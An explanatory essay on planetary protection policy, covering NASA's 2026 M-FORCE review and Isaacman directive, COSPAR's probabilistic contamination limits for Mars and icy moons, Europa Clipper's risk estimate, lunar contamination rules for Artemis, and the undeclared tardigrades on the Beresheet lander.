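In late August 2026 NASA invited applications for a team of outside experts called M-FORCE. Cowing (2026) reports in *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* that the team was to use more than 60 years of data on the atmosphere and surface of Mars to reassess the chances that microbes get out, survive and grow. It was also to judge the effectiveness of the cleaning methods inherited from Viking. NASA limited the work to Mars orbiters and Category IVa landers and gave the team from September through November to finish.

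NASA's call for applicants had already specified a "performance-based, probabilistic approach", so the team's task was to supply better numbers for the calculation rather than to evaluate the approach itself.

Isaacman's directive came out on 29 September, when the team was just starting. It told NASA to "immediately" begin returning to a baseline limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission, and to replace "prescriptive bioburden rules" with models of how microbes get out, spread and survive. Missions actively searching for life would keep their existing requirements. By December, NASA's planetary protection officer was to recommend changes for every body NASA explores, a much wider task than M-FORCE's. The officer was to consult COSPAR "as appropriate", without presuming commitments or timelines.

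This limit is closer to the one NASA set for each Viking spacecraft than to COSPAR's 1964 limit on organisms aboard, though Isaacman called it a return to the original limit.

On the same day, the COSPAR Panel endorsed a change to its Mars policy after a year of consultation. According to the COSPAR statement that Cowing published, teams could keep using the spore limits or choose a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of each step towards a harm into one estimate. Teams that chose the assessment would have to show that the probability of "a contamination event" was at most 1 in 10,000 per mission over 50 years.

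The two plans use the same number, but COSPAR would add a second route for Mars, while Isaacman wants NASA to move away from spore limits in general. They may also limit different things. Isaacman refers to exposing another world to life "that could survive and proliferate", while COSPAR's statement does not define a contamination event. If the event is the release of a live spore, the example lander fails badly because it releases about 300, but if the event is growth, the lander may pass, with a risk thousands of times below the limit.

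Based on what NASA and COSPAR had made public, neither change was final by early December 2026. The Panel's proposal needed approval from the COSPAR Bureau, which had not announced a decision. The Bureau could already have decided, since it approved the previous version in November 2025 and COSPAR didn't publish it until the following January.

Cowing (2026) reported on 26 October, in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection*, that M-FORCE had met in Cleveland that autumn. Its eight outside members, who included microbiologists, Mars scientists and a professor of law, worked under a steering committee of NASA staff. They were to give Isaacman their findings "in the coming weeks", and NASA would release them "once approved". By early December, NASA had published neither the findings nor the recommendations due that month.

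### Better models, same unknown

The case for modelling is good. Under a spore limit, a lander bound for a dry plain faces much the same rules as one that might reach somewhere slightly damp, unless the damp place is officially a special region. A team gets no credit for sealing microbes inside a part that will never open. A model can account for both the landing site and the sealed parts, and it can show which precautions reduce the risk and which only cost money. Scientists also know far more about Martian weather, ultraviolet light and soil than they did in 1978.

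Detailed models are not new. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* distinguished several ways in which microbes could leave a Viking lander and calculated a separate chance of growth for each. It put the probability of contamination at 6 in a million per lander, well within NASA's limit. The extra detail helped to model release and transport, but the result still depended on estimates of growth.

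The 1992 advisers gave up on the calculation for that reason. They saw "no utility" in further attempts to estimate growth, and doubted that anyone could determine how often liquid water occurs near the surface without measurements on Mars, or perhaps even with them. The National Research Council wrote in 2006 that the scientific basis for growth estimates was still "strongly limited". Researchers have since improved their models of how long microbes survive. M-FORCE had three months to reassess growth as well, enough time to gather expert opinion but not to run many experiments.

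Experience will not reveal a bad model either. If 100 missions each run a 1 in 10,000 risk, the chance of any contamination is about 1 percent. If the model is wrong and the real risk is ten times higher, the chance is still only about 10 percent, and people might not notice the contamination if it happened. Blizovsky likewise argues that the value of such a model depends on its assumptions and on how NASA tests them.

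A modern risk assessment can show the uncertainty by using a range for each factor instead of the old formula's single number. But the rule then has to specify which value in the range to use. The example lander passes easily with the best estimate from 1970 but fails by a factor of 300 with the extreme upper value. The average is a reasonable compromise, but it depends heavily on the unlikely high values. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that P_g is as high as 1 in 10,000, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10 million to the average, which is 33 times the best estimate. Neither Isaacman's directive nor COSPAR's announcement specifies which value to use.

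The new limit might also fail to address the main reason for the present one, which is that even dead microbes could confuse later experiments. If it covered only growth, NASA would need another rule to protect a future search for life. Keeping the strict requirements for life-seeking missions would only partly solve this, because an earlier, dirtier lander may already have contaminated the site.

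It is unclear whether Isaacman wants the new limit to become stricter or looser. He wrote that NASA's objective was to "further reduce this threshold", based on science, reliability data and "NASA's goals". Taken literally, this means lowering the permitted probability, which would make the rule stricter, and Blizovsky reads it that way. But the directive's stated purpose includes exploring faster with fewer prescriptive rules, so Isaacman may have meant loosening the limit.

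NASA could tighten the probability limit and still let a lander carry more spores. With the 1978 growth estimate and the same chances of survival and release, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow a billion spores. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow 100 million, more than 300 times as many as COSPAR allows on a lander's surfaces today.

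## Stricter rules for wet places on Mars and for icy moons

Viking's results had convinced most specialists that ordinary Martian ground was too cold and dry for Earth microbes. But by 2002, orbiters had photographed gullies that water might have carved recently and had detected large amounts of ice within a metre of the surface at high latitudes. That year, although no spacecraft was known to have contaminated anything, COSPAR added special regions to its policy, with stricter limits for missions that enter them.

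### Setting the limits for growth

The 2002 definition had no numbers. COSPAR wanted simple measures of habitability that scientists could model or detect from orbit, according to Doran and Olson-Francis in *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*. Expert groups chose temperature and water activity, which describes how much of the water in a material is available to living things. A saturated solution of table salt has a water activity of about 0.75, and honey about 0.6.

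Each group started from the most extreme conditions in which anyone had reported microbes multiplying, then added a safety margin.

| Review | Coldest reported growth | Temperature limit | Driest reported growth | Water activity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Mars special regions group, 2006 | −15°C | −20°C | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| COSPAR colloquium, 2010 | −15°C | −25°C | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Second special regions group, 2014 | −18°C | −23°C | 0.605 | 0.5 |
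| American and European review, 2015 | −18°C | −25°C | 0.605 | 0.5 |
| COSPAR colloquium, 2015 | −18°C | −28°C | 0.605 | 0.5 |

Lowering the temperature limit makes the rule stricter, because more of Mars then counts as warm enough for microbes to grow. The limit fell by 8°C between 2006 and 2015, but the lowest temperature at which microbes had been observed to grow fell by only 3°C. The other 5°C, more than half of the change, came from doubling the safety margin. Some margin is sensible, since microbes near their limits grow so slowly that an experiment could end before anyone detected growth.

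The margin for water has instead shrunk, because the limit has stayed at 0.5 while the record fell to 0.585 in 2017. The margin may now be gone. In *Growth of microorganisms in a Martian regolith simulant at reduced water activity*, Basapathi Raghavendra, Zorzano and Martin-Torres (2026) studied microbes in an artificial Martian soil. According to Doran and Olson-Francis, DNA accumulated in a way that could mean the microbes were replicating at a water activity of 0.34 or lower.

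An increase in DNA is weaker evidence than a count of dividing cells, so COSPAR has reason to wait for more experiments. The finding might also make little practical difference on Mars, which the researchers say is never damp enough and warm enough at the same time.

### What Category IVc demands

A mission that investigates a special region belongs to Category IVc, even if it has no instruments for finding life. It must meet the ordinary limits for Mars landers, plus the limit of 30 surface spores that applies to life-seeking missions. If it lands inside the region, the 30-spore limit applies to the whole lander. If it lands elsewhere and then drives or drills into the region, the team can apply that limit only to the parts that will touch the region, as long as those parts stay clean until they get there.

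A spacecraft can also create a special region. A lander with a nuclear power source gives off heat for years, and if it crashed into buried ice, it could create a warm, wet pocket around any microbes it carried. COSPAR wants teams to assess this case by case.

### Curiosity's drill bits

NASA first placed the Curiosity rover in Category IVc and planned to keep its drill bits sterile. Technicians sealed the bits in a box that was to stay closed until the rover reached Mars. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory then worried that a rough landing might damage the mechanism for loading a bit, which would leave the rover unable to drill. Before launch they opened the box and mounted one bit in the drill.

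They did not consult Catharine Conley, NASA's planetary protection officer, beforehand. She found out shortly before the launch on 26 November 2011. At the start of that month NASA moved the mission to Category IVa, which allowed Curiosity to work on Mars as long as it stayed away from ice and liquid water.

The engineers had a sensible reason for opening the box, and the change seemed to do little harm because Gale Crater, where Curiosity was going, showed no sign of ice near the surface. But a mission's category is supposed to determine how clean the spacecraft must be, and in this case the category was set to fit the spacecraft's condition. If the engineers had asked Conley first, she could have weighed the risk to the drill against the loss of access to wet sites. By the time she knew, the next launch opportunity was about two years away and she had few good options.

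### The dark streaks

The lost access soon mattered. In August 2011, Alfred McEwen and colleagues had described dark streaks a few metres wide on steep Martian slopes. The streaks grew downhill in warm seasons, faded in cold ones and came back the next year, a pattern that seeping salt water might produce. The 2014 special regions group was unsure what caused these "recurring slope lineae" and advised treating them as special regions until someone showed otherwise. In 2015, Lujendra Ojha and colleagues reported signs of hydrated salts at four of the sites, and NASA announced evidence that liquid water flowed on present-day Mars.

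Scientists had also noticed possible streaks on the mountain that Curiosity was climbing, a few kilometres from its planned route. In 2016 NASA considered how close the rover could safely go. Photographing the streaks from a distance raised little objection, but touching one would have taken a rover that NASA had not cleaned for the purpose into a possible special region. Sterile drill bits would not have been enough, because COSPAR's rule covers everything that touches the region, including the wheels. Curiosity never sampled a streak, so the main evidence about them has come from orbit.

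The evidence has since shifted towards a dry explanation. In 2017 Colin Dundas and colleagues found that the streaks end on slopes about as steep as those where flowing dry sand stops. Water should have been able to continue onto gentler ground. Other researchers then showed that processing the orbital data could produce false signs of the salts. In 2025 Valentin Bickel and Adomas Valantinas used machine learning to map about 500,000 slope streaks, a related but longer-lasting kind. They found that these streaks were associated with wind and dust, and found no good evidence of a link to water.

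Some sites could still have a little brine, but these results make sliding dust or sand the better explanation. The precaution was reasonable in 2016, when scientists had decent evidence for water and could not have undone a mistake. But it kept away a rover that might have helped find out whether there was water.

### Why one cell matters in an ocean

Europa, Ganymede and Callisto, three large moons of Jupiter, probably have oceans under their ice. Each may contain more water than all of Earth's oceans, according to *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* (Witasse, Sarri and colleagues, 2026).

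For Europa, engineers assume that the water is habitable, so a single living cell that reaches it counts as contamination. They therefore leave out the chance of growth, which is the most important factor in the calculations for Mars. This is deliberately cautious, since most microbes need specific conditions and would probably die. But if one did multiply, currents could carry its descendants throughout the ocean, leaving scientists no clean part to study.

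Counting a single cell as contamination also makes ordinary cleaning less useful. If a spacecraft carries N microbes and each has a chance s of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is:

1 − (1 − s)^N

Suppose a spacecraft carries a million microbes and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving. On average 100 survive, so at least one almost certainly does. Removing 90 percent of the microbes leaves an average of 10 survivors, and the chance that at least one survives is still over 99.99 percent. Engineers would have to remove 99.9 percent to bring that chance down to about 10 percent. It is often easier to keep the spacecraft from hitting the moon.

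### Galileo and Cassini

NASA launched the Galileo orbiter in 1989 without sterilizing it, before anyone had strong evidence of an ocean on Europa. Galileo's magnetic measurements then provided much of that evidence. By 2003 the spacecraft was almost out of fuel, and once it ran out, nobody could have stopped it from eventually hitting Europa. So NASA sent it into Jupiter's atmosphere on 21 September of that year.

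NASA likewise steered Cassini, which had orbited Saturn since 2004, into the planet on 15 September 2017. Cassini had discovered water vapour and ice spraying from Enceladus, a small moon with an ocean, and NASA did not want the spacecraft to hit Enceladus or Titan. Both Galileo and Cassini carried plutonium generators, which could have warmed the ice around any wreckage. NASA could dispose of them in Jupiter and Saturn because both planets are in the lenient Category II.

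In each case the mission's own discovery led NASA to take more care. NASA gave up little, since both spacecraft were near the end of their useful lives. In its last months Cassini even flew between Saturn and its rings, which would have been too risky earlier. These disposals are good evidence that NASA took the new risk seriously, but they don't show what it would have given up in the middle of a mission.

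Juno, which has orbited Jupiter since 2016, no longer needs the same treatment to protect Europa. Benardini and colleagues reported in January 2026 that its future path rules out an accidental impact there.

### Europa Clipper's calculation

In 2000 the National Academies advised that even the first mission to Europa should meet the highest reasonable standard, and that the moon needed protection for an open-ended period. NASA later limited each mission's chance of contaminating liquid water there to 1 in 10,000 and set the protection period to end in the year 3000.

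Europa Clipper, a NASA spacecraft launched in October 2024, is due to reach Jupiter in April 2030 and make 49 close flybys of Europa. A failure at the wrong moment could leave it on a collision course. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (McCoy, DiNicola and colleagues, 2021) broke the risk into three steps and estimated each with optimistic, central and pessimistic inputs.

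| Step | Optimistic | Central | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper hits Europa | 0.42% | 1.25% | 2.43% |
| Ice with microbes on it is resurfaced in time, if Clipper hits | 0.0066% | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| A microbe survives, if both happen | 70% | 68% | 98% |
| All three | 0.002 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |

"Resurfacing" means any geological process that changes the surface and might carry material down. The team estimated its rate from the age of Europa's surface, which must be young because it has few craters. If the average age is 20 million years, a given square kilometre has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being resurfaced in 1,000 years. Debris spread over 100 square kilometres would have about a 1 in 200 chance of landing on at least one patch that is resurfaced in that time. The team cautiously assumed that any resurfacing could immediately bring microbes into contact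 with water.

The central estimate, about 1 in 44,000, is well within the limit, but the pessimistic estimate is eight times the limit. *Rethinking planetary protection*, a 2025 paper on the transfer of life between planets, quotes the same central estimate. NASA used the central estimate to show compliance, which is defensible because the pessimistic inputs are unlikely to all be correct at once. Clipper would have failed a rule that required even the pessimistic estimate to be within the limit.

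Geology lowers the estimate far more than biology does. According to *Modeling the Forward Probability of Contamination (PC)* (DiNicola, 2026), large-scale efforts to remove microbes from Clipper would not have reduced the risk much, but defining an end to the period of protection was "imperative". A period of 10,000 years would make the chance of resurfacing about ten times higher and, if survival stayed the same, raise the central estimate to about 2 in 10,000. With the open-ended period proposed in 2000, resurfacing would eventually become almost certain.

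JUICE, the European Space Agency's mission to the same moons, will fly past Europa only twice, in July 2032. Its planners avoided a long analysis of microbes and ice by showing that the chance of hitting Europa was itself below 1 in 10,000. Witasse and colleagues explain that this figure covers both a sudden fault just before a flyby and a dead spacecraft drifting for 1,000 years. Clipper's planners could not have used this approach, because their central estimate of the chance of an impact is 125 times that limit.

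### The 2026 policy for icy worlds

Until January 2026, Europa and Enceladus were the only bodies named in COSPAR's strict rules for icy worlds. Many other icy worlds were in Category II, some under a provisional label that required more analysis and that COSPAR found cumbersome. But data from several missions suggested that oceans might be more common. Ganymede and Titan may have deep oceans, and Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, may once have had one.

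The new policy therefore covers all icy worlds, defined as nearly round bodies whose outermost layer is mostly water ice by volume. Thin coatings don't count as the outermost layer, so Titan qualifies despite its organic soil. COSPAR lists 27 known or suspected icy worlds, including Europa and Pluto. The list omits Umbriel, an icy moon of Uranus, although it seems to fit the definition and is about the same size as Ariel, which is listed.

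Ceres was a borderline case. Neveu (2024), in *Thoughts on suggestions by COSPAR PPP to update the PP policy*, asked what would be lost by lowering the proposed ice threshold from 50 percent to 20 percent to include it. COSPAR kept the requirement that a body be mostly ice but included Ceres anyway, calling this the conservative choice. It cited a general view among scientists that Ceres's outer layer is more than half ice.

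The strict default puts flybys and orbiters in Category III and landers in Category IV. For little-known bodies such as the moons of Uranus, this shifts the burden of proof to the mission, which used to benefit from a lack of evidence for an ocean.

COSPAR also changed the condition that triggers concern from liquid water to a temperature above −28°C, the limit developed for Mars. Some brines stay liquid below −40°C but have too little available water for life. Ice at −28°C has a water activity well above 0.5, so temperature is the only limit that matters there. The new condition excludes very cold brines and includes warm ice that contains no liquid. Including warm ice can make the rule stricter, because debris sinking through an ice shell would reach warm ice before it reached the ocean.

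The 1,000-year period for icy worlds starts at the beginning of this century, so later missions to them have less time to account for. The period for Mars has no fixed start.

### The two-step test on Ganymede and Europa

In the first step of the test, a team estimates the chance that any part of its spacecraft, whether or not it carries microbes, will reach a place warmer than −28°C within the protected period. If the chance is below 1 in 10,000, the mission can be in Category II. Heat from a crash doesn't count unless it opens a path to naturally warm ice below.

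If the mission fails this step, the team must show that the chance of delivering a living organism to such a place is below 1 in 10,000. The team can now take into account how many microbes are aboard and how many would die from radiation, the impact or the slow descent through the ice. It must also look for organisms that could survive the trip and multiply there, which a standard spore count would not reveal.

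JUICE illustrates how the new policy would work at Ganymede, although the policy does not apply to spacecraft already on their way. The mission is due to end in October 2035 with an uncontrolled crash on the moon, so the chance of reaching the surface is 100 percent. The result then depends on how quickly debris could sink. A 2013 study for the mission by Olivier Grasset and colleagues found that, for a range of impact conditions, debris would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice warmer than −28°C. About 965 years of the protected period will remain at the time of the crash, so JUICE passes the first step and its team does not need to sterilize it.

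This result depends on physics and on a value judgement about how long the protected period should be. If that period were 10,000 years, the same study would no longer be enough. The study also gives a minimum travel time rather than a probability, so a team still has to argue that the chance it missed a faster route is less than 1 in 10,000, and the sevenfold margin supports that argument but is not sufficient on its own.

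On Europa, water may lie in pockets near the surface and may vent into space. COSPAR expects teams to find it very difficult to pass the first step there. For Clipper, multiplying the central estimates for the chances of impact and resurfacing gives about 0.3 in 10,000, which would pass without a microbe count, but the pessimistic estimates give about 8 in 10,000, which would fail. COSPAR asks for worst-case assumptions about the impact, so a mission like Clipper would probably have to go on to the second step.

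### Can anyone test a thousand-year probability?

Nobody can wait until the year 3000 to check an estimate. Critics also had more specific complaints about the arithmetic. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) describes the method recommended for Europa in 2000, which multiplied a chain of factors, as a method once used for Mars had done.

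The 2012 National Academies report found no defensible way to improve this calculation. Scientists could not estimate most of the factors even to within an order of magnitude. The factors also overlapped. In the example from 2000, radiation and vacuum on the journey and radiation near Europa together cut the number of microbes by a factor of between a million and 100 billion. But many of the microbes that would die near Europa would already have died on the way, so the calculation counted some deaths twice.

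Microbes on one spacecraft also go where it goes. Suppose 1,000 of them survive a crash on a moon where one-thousandth of the surface is active. If they all land together, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they all reach an active spot, and otherwise none do. Contamination is therefore unlikely, even though the average number of microbes reaching an active spot is one.

The committee recommended a series of yes-or-no questions instead, such as whether current data indicate that a spacecraft's debris could reach a habitable place. If none of the answers was reassuring, the mission would need stringent sterilization or might be cancelled.

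COSPAR kept the probability limit, and Clipper's team has produced the best reply to critics so far. McCoy and colleagues say their model accounts for the dependence between factors. It estimates the chance of resurfacing given a particular impact, and then the chance of survival given that impact and resurfacing. This largely answers the complaints about double counting and shared fate.

The inputs are still uncertain, but Clipper's result depends mainly on a version of the chance of landing at an active site, which the committee thought might be the one factor that scientists could estimate with some confidence. Scientists can also check parts of the model, for example by testing how microbes respond to radiation. Clipper and JUICE should improve the estimates for Europa's ice, but only after both have been launched.

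Yes-or-no questions would rely on the same uncertain geology. Someone could answer that debris cannot reach Europa's ocean in 1,000 years without having to say how sure they are. Calculating a probability at least shows that Clipper's estimate for resurfacing is 13 times higher with pessimistic inputs than with central ones. COSPAR's 2026 policy calls for "a conservative estimate of poorly known parameters" but does not specify how conservative, and whether Clipper meets the limit depends on that choice.

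## The Moon: rules raised in 2008 and narrowed for Artemis

Nobody expects microbes from Earth to grow on the Moon, so COSPAR asks lunar missions for documents and lists rather than spore counts or probability calculations. It tightened these rules in 2008 and loosened most of them in 2021, while NASA was preparing to land astronauts near the south pole under its Artemis programme.

### From Category I to Category II

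Scientists concluded from the Apollo samples that the Moon was too dry for life, and even for the chemistry that leads to it. Lunar missions therefore belonged in COSPAR's Category I, which has no requirements.

The Moon's axis tilts by only 1.5°, so sunlight never reaches the floors of some polar craters. According to the National Academies' *Planetary Protection for the Study of Lunar Volatiles* (2020), some of these permanently shadowed regions may have been dark for two billion years or more. At roughly −230°C to −160°C, they can keep water, ammonia and carbon dioxide frozen for billions of years.

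In 2008, as evidence of polar ice grew, COSPAR moved the whole Moon to Category II and asked for an organic inventory, a list of the carbon-based materials aboard in amounts above 1 kilogram and of whatever the engines and life support might release. The next year, NASA crashed a rocket stage into Cabeus, a crater near the south pole. The debris contained about 5.6 percent water by weight, along with ammonia and simple organic compounds such as methanol.

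Scientists want to study this ice because comets and meteorites brought water and organic material to the Earth and the Moon. Geological activity has erased the early record of these deliveries on Earth, but some of the record may survive in the Moon's craters. The hydrogen isotopes in lunar ice, for example, could help show where the Earth's oceans came from.

### What could spoil the ice

The National Academies' committee considered microbes a negligible threat to this research. It cited a model in which sunlight, heat and vacuum had sterilized the outer surfaces of every lander by 2019. The model predicted that by 2030 at most 10 cells would survive deep inside each spacecraft, except for one Chinese lander, which might still have about 129,000.

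Microbes may survive better in the Moon's dark craters. Tognetti (2026), in *Astronaut Microbes Might Survive at Moon's Pole, NASA Warns*, and Riddle (2026), in *Microbes might get freeze-dried on the moon's south pole*, describe NASA research on whether microbes that arrive with astronauts could survive there. The committee thought that old polar ice might hold microbes that meteorite impacts had blasted off the Earth long ago, which would be a valuable find. A freeze-dried microbe from an astronaut can't multiply, but scientists could mistake it for one of these. The committee also argued that scientists could recognize contamination by comparing it with Earth organisms, but the ancient microbes would be Earth organisms too. Scientists could probably still tell the ancient microbes apart by their depth in the ice and the damage to their DNA.

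Organic molecules are the greater concern, and they have already complicated a search for amino acids in Apollo samples. Scientists found up to about 43 parts per billion, but isotopes in one of the amino acids, glycine, pointed mainly to contamination from Earth. The amounts did not depend on the samples' original distance from the Apollo 17 lander, so its exhaust was probably not the main source.

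Exhaust from a landing anywhere on the Moon can reach the polar ice. The Moon has almost no air to block the molecules, so they hop across the surface until sunlight breaks them up, they escape or they freeze somewhere cold. In Scientific American's *Will Increasing Traffic to the Moon Contaminate Its Precious Ice?*, the planetary scientist Parvathy Prem describes a simulation in which 30 to 40 percent of a lander's water vapour was still on the Moon two months later. Paiva and Sinibaldi modelled the exhaust from Argonaut, a planned European lander, in *Can Spacecraft-Borne Contamination Compromise Our Understanding of Lunar Ice Chemistry?* (2025). In their simulation, molecules released at the south pole reached the north pole in less than two lunar days (about two months), according to Starlust's *Lunar landers could accidentally ruin the hunt for biological building blocks*.

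The quantities are very small, however. The National Academies estimated an upper limit for a 100-tonne crewed lander:

1. The lander burns about 12,800 kilograms of propellant close enough to the surface for the exhaust to settle there.
2. If all of it froze in the permanently shadowed regions, spread evenly over 17,000 square kilometres, it would leave about 0.8 milligrams per square metre.
3. An instrument that scooped up the top half-centimetre of soil would collect 7.5 kilograms per square metre.
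4. Water from the exhaust would make up less than 0.000008 percent of that sample. At the concentration found in Cabeus, natural water would outweigh it by about 700,000 to 1.

A lander touching down beside a dark crater would presumably leave more exhaust there than the average. Exhaust could also matter more for an organic compound that is naturally much rarer than water. The committee could not say how much contamination would be harmful, because nobody had studied the question or decided which polar experiments mattered most. But it expected the exhaust to stay in the top few centimetres for tens of thousands of years, which should protect the deeper ice until somebody drills into it.

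### NASA's directive of July 2020

On 9 July 2020 NASA issued an interim directive that divided the Moon into two categories. Category I-L covered nearly the whole surface and had no requirements. Category II-L covered the areas south of 79°S and north of 86°N, plus the Apollo sites and other historic landing sites. A mission to a Category II-L area had to list the biological material aboard, living or dead, and a crewed mission also had to list the biological waste it would leave behind.

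The narrowed rules were a poor match for the scientific concern. NASA dropped the organic inventory for every landing, even at the poles, and asked instead for a list of microbes, a requirement the National Academies found "not scientifically justified". The committee did want missions to report organisms sent on purpose, such as the tardigrades that crashed on the Moon in 2019. A lander at the equator did not have to report anything, although some of its exhaust could freeze at the poles. Including historic sites also extended planetary protection to heritage, which is reasonable to protect but has little to do with the origin of life.

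The directive applied only to missions with some NASA involvement. NASA cancelled it in September 2021 with *NPR 8715.24*, its procedures for robotic missions, and by 2026 was using COSPAR's lunar categories.

### What a mission must do now

COSPAR's Panel announced its own version on 18 May 2021. It kept the Moon in Category II but added two subcategories for landings. The 2026 COSPAR policy sets these duties:

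| Category | Missions | Documents | Materials to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Flybys and orbiters | Yes | None |
| IIa | Landings elsewhere on the Moon | Yes | Volatile organic material, leftover propellant and combustion products that the spacecraft releases or leaves behind |
| IIb | Landings south of 79°S, north of 86°N or in any permanently shadowed region | Yes | All organic materials present in amounts above 1 kilogram, including those in payloads, plus releases from engines and life support |

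The documents are a short plan, reports before and after launch, a report after the encounter and a final report on where the hardware ended up. COSPAR suggests that an inventory give each item's composition, mass, use and supplier, and how much gas it gives off. A IIb inventory should allow for plausible failures as well as the planned landing.

COSPAR's policy does not require a lunar mission to count spores, sterilize anything or use a cleanroom. It sets no limit on the organic material a lander may carry or leave behind. It does not close any part of the Moon to landings, and neither did the 2008 rule.

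The split between IIa and IIb makes scientific sense. Exhaust can spread around the Moon within hours, so every landing mission has to report it. Paint, rubber and adhesives release gas slowly and contaminate only the area nearby, so a list of them is useful mainly for landings near the ice.

This scheme has a gap for orbiters, many of which eventually crash. COSPAR asks for no organic inventory for an orbiter, even one likely to hit polar ice, although NASA did prepare one for GRAIL, a pair of orbiters that it deliberately crashed in 2012. Genova (2026), in *Linking Lunar Orbital Dynamics to Planetary Protection Policy*, simulated 6,191 low orbits that passed over or near the poles. Every one ended in a crash within two years, mostly in the southern hemisphere. Genova suggests choosing orbits that decay towards less sensitive places.

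### Was this a relaxation?

COSPAR called the 2021 change a "net relaxation" in a statement reprinted in Space Daily's *The role of the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (2021). It said the protected polar regions made up less than 1 percent of the Moon's surface. The two polar caps come to about 1.04 percent, but the change still eased the rule for nearly all landing sites.

The description is accurate relative to the rules of 2008. Orbiters no longer need an inventory, and most landers need a shorter one. But a lander near the poles still has to list everything, and even a lander at the equator has more to report than it would have before 2008. "Narrowing" better describes the whole period, because COSPAR first applied a concern about the poles to the entire Moon and then confined the strictest part of the rule to the places that had prompted the concern.

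NASA's 2020 directive was more of a relaxation because it also removed the requirement for an organic inventory at the poles, before any mission had landed there to study the ice.

### Science and the pressure from Artemis

NASA gave scientific and practical reasons for its directive. Axios' *NASA changes rules to protect Moon, Mars from contamination* (2020) quotes then-administrator Jim Bridenstine on the need to protect "very important scientific sites" from biological contamination. In an announcement carried by SpaceNews, NASA also presented planetary protection as a way to enable exploration and commercial work.

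The order of events suggests that exploration mattered more. In 2019 a review board set up by NASA recommended studying how much of the Moon could return to Category I, because different rules for different places could "significantly simplify and enhance exploration opportunities". The National Academies supported such a study in April 2020. NASA issued the directive in July without completing the study, and the National Academies' committee did not meet on lunar contamination until September. The committee then advised that the conservative course was to keep COSPAR's existing rule until missions had examined the polar ice directly.

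It's also unclear how much work the directive saved. Category II requires only documents, which NASA missions had prepared routinely. The National Academies heard conflicting claims about whether an inventory was too expensive for small commercial missions, but could not resolve them.

Scientific concerns had more influence on COSPAR's version. In spring 2020 its Panel surveyed about 130 lunar specialists, and according to Scientific American more than 70 percent of those who answered worried that contamination could compromise the record in the ice. Most supported some combination of measuring exhaust, listing organic materials and setting aside protected areas. COSPAR's representatives concluded that limiting the inventory to gases from engines and life support might be justified. Category IIa now requires something close to this.

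The research on exhaust explains where COSPAR drew the lines, but Artemis and the commercial landers probably explain why it changed the rule in 2021. Science alone doesn't explain the timing, because an unnecessary list of paints and adhesives wastes some time but does no harm to the ice. Several countries and companies were planning landings, and COSPAR said it wanted lunar exploration to be sustainable and to use local resources.

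Critics such as Universe Today object that even under the stricter rule, giving COSPAR a list of materials does little to protect the sites. A list can still help a scientist who finds an unexpected molecule in the ice work out whether a lander brought it, but only if the scientist can search the list. In 2020, NASA's planetary protection officer said that the agency's inventories were not organized for easy use.

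### A base at the south pole

In March 2026 NASA announced plans for a base near the Moon's south pole. The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reports that the agency wants up to 30 robotic landings, starting in 2027, and expects to spend about $20 billion on the base over seven years. After the first Artemis landings, NASA hopes to send a crew every six months.

These missions fall into Category IIb, so each needs a full organic inventory. COSPAR's policy would not stop the base or limit its size. Each mission has its own report, and the policy does not cap their combined releases.

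A rough estimate from the National Academies' figures is that 30 robotic landers weighing a tonne each could leave about 4,800 kilograms of exhaust on the Moon, less than half the amount from a single 100-tonne crewed lander. But the small landers would probably burn hydrazine-based fuels, and their exhaust would contain about 3 kilograms of methane in all. The crewed lander would burn methane with oxygen so completely that its exhaust would contain only about a tenth of a gram of organic compounds. These figures, like any inventory limited to engine exhaust, leave out cabin air, leaks and any unburned methane that the crew vents, which could easily be the larger source.

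Digging may do more damage than landing. Drills and excavators can carry contamination down to ice that exhaust would not reach, and mining the ice for water or fuel would destroy the record. COSPAR's lunar rules cover what a spacecraft brings but don't limit how much ice it may remove. In 2021 the Panel noted a need to discuss research reserves like those in Antarctica, but the 2026 policy doesn't create any. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* that researchers are calling for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon.

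A simpler precaution would be to collect clean samples first. The National Academies recommended learning what was naturally in the polar craters before many more missions landed, and having that knowledge before large-scale mining or human exploration began. With landings due to start in 2027, NASA has little time to do this. Its lunar rules may change again, since the September 2026 directive that Cowing reproduced also covers the Moon.

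## The Beresheet tardigrades and the authorization of private missions

COSPAR's lunar rules depend on operators knowing what their spacecraft carry and reporting it honestly. In April 2019 the private Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dormant tardigrades, animals that are usually less than a millimetre long and can survive for years without water. The people who built and flew the lander did not know the tardigrades were aboard.

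Beresheet belonged to SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit, and Israel Aerospace Industries built it. The tardigrades were in its "Lunar Library", a DVD-sized archive supplied by the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that wants to keep backups of human civilization off Earth. A SpaceX rocket launched the lander from the United States on 22 February, and it crashed into the Sea of Serenity on 11 April.

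### Who knew

That August, Arch's founder, Nova Spivack, revealed that tardigrades had been aboard. TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload* reports that he had planned to send living material on later missions. But a few weeks before he was due to deliver the library, he and an engineer decided to add tardigrades and human DNA. They put some of the animals in resin and others on tape. "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing," Spivack told Mashable, explaining that space agencies dislike last-minute changes.

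The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)* reports that Spivack told neither SpaceIL nor Israel Aerospace Industries about the tardigrades. The evidence that the tardigrades were aboard is mainly his word, and The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* complains that his story kept changing.

### What the FAA reviewed

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews what a rocket will carry before it licenses a private American launch. It consults other agencies, including NASA and the Departments of Defense and State, about whether the payload would endanger public health, property, national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations. It starts by assuming that the payload poses no such danger.

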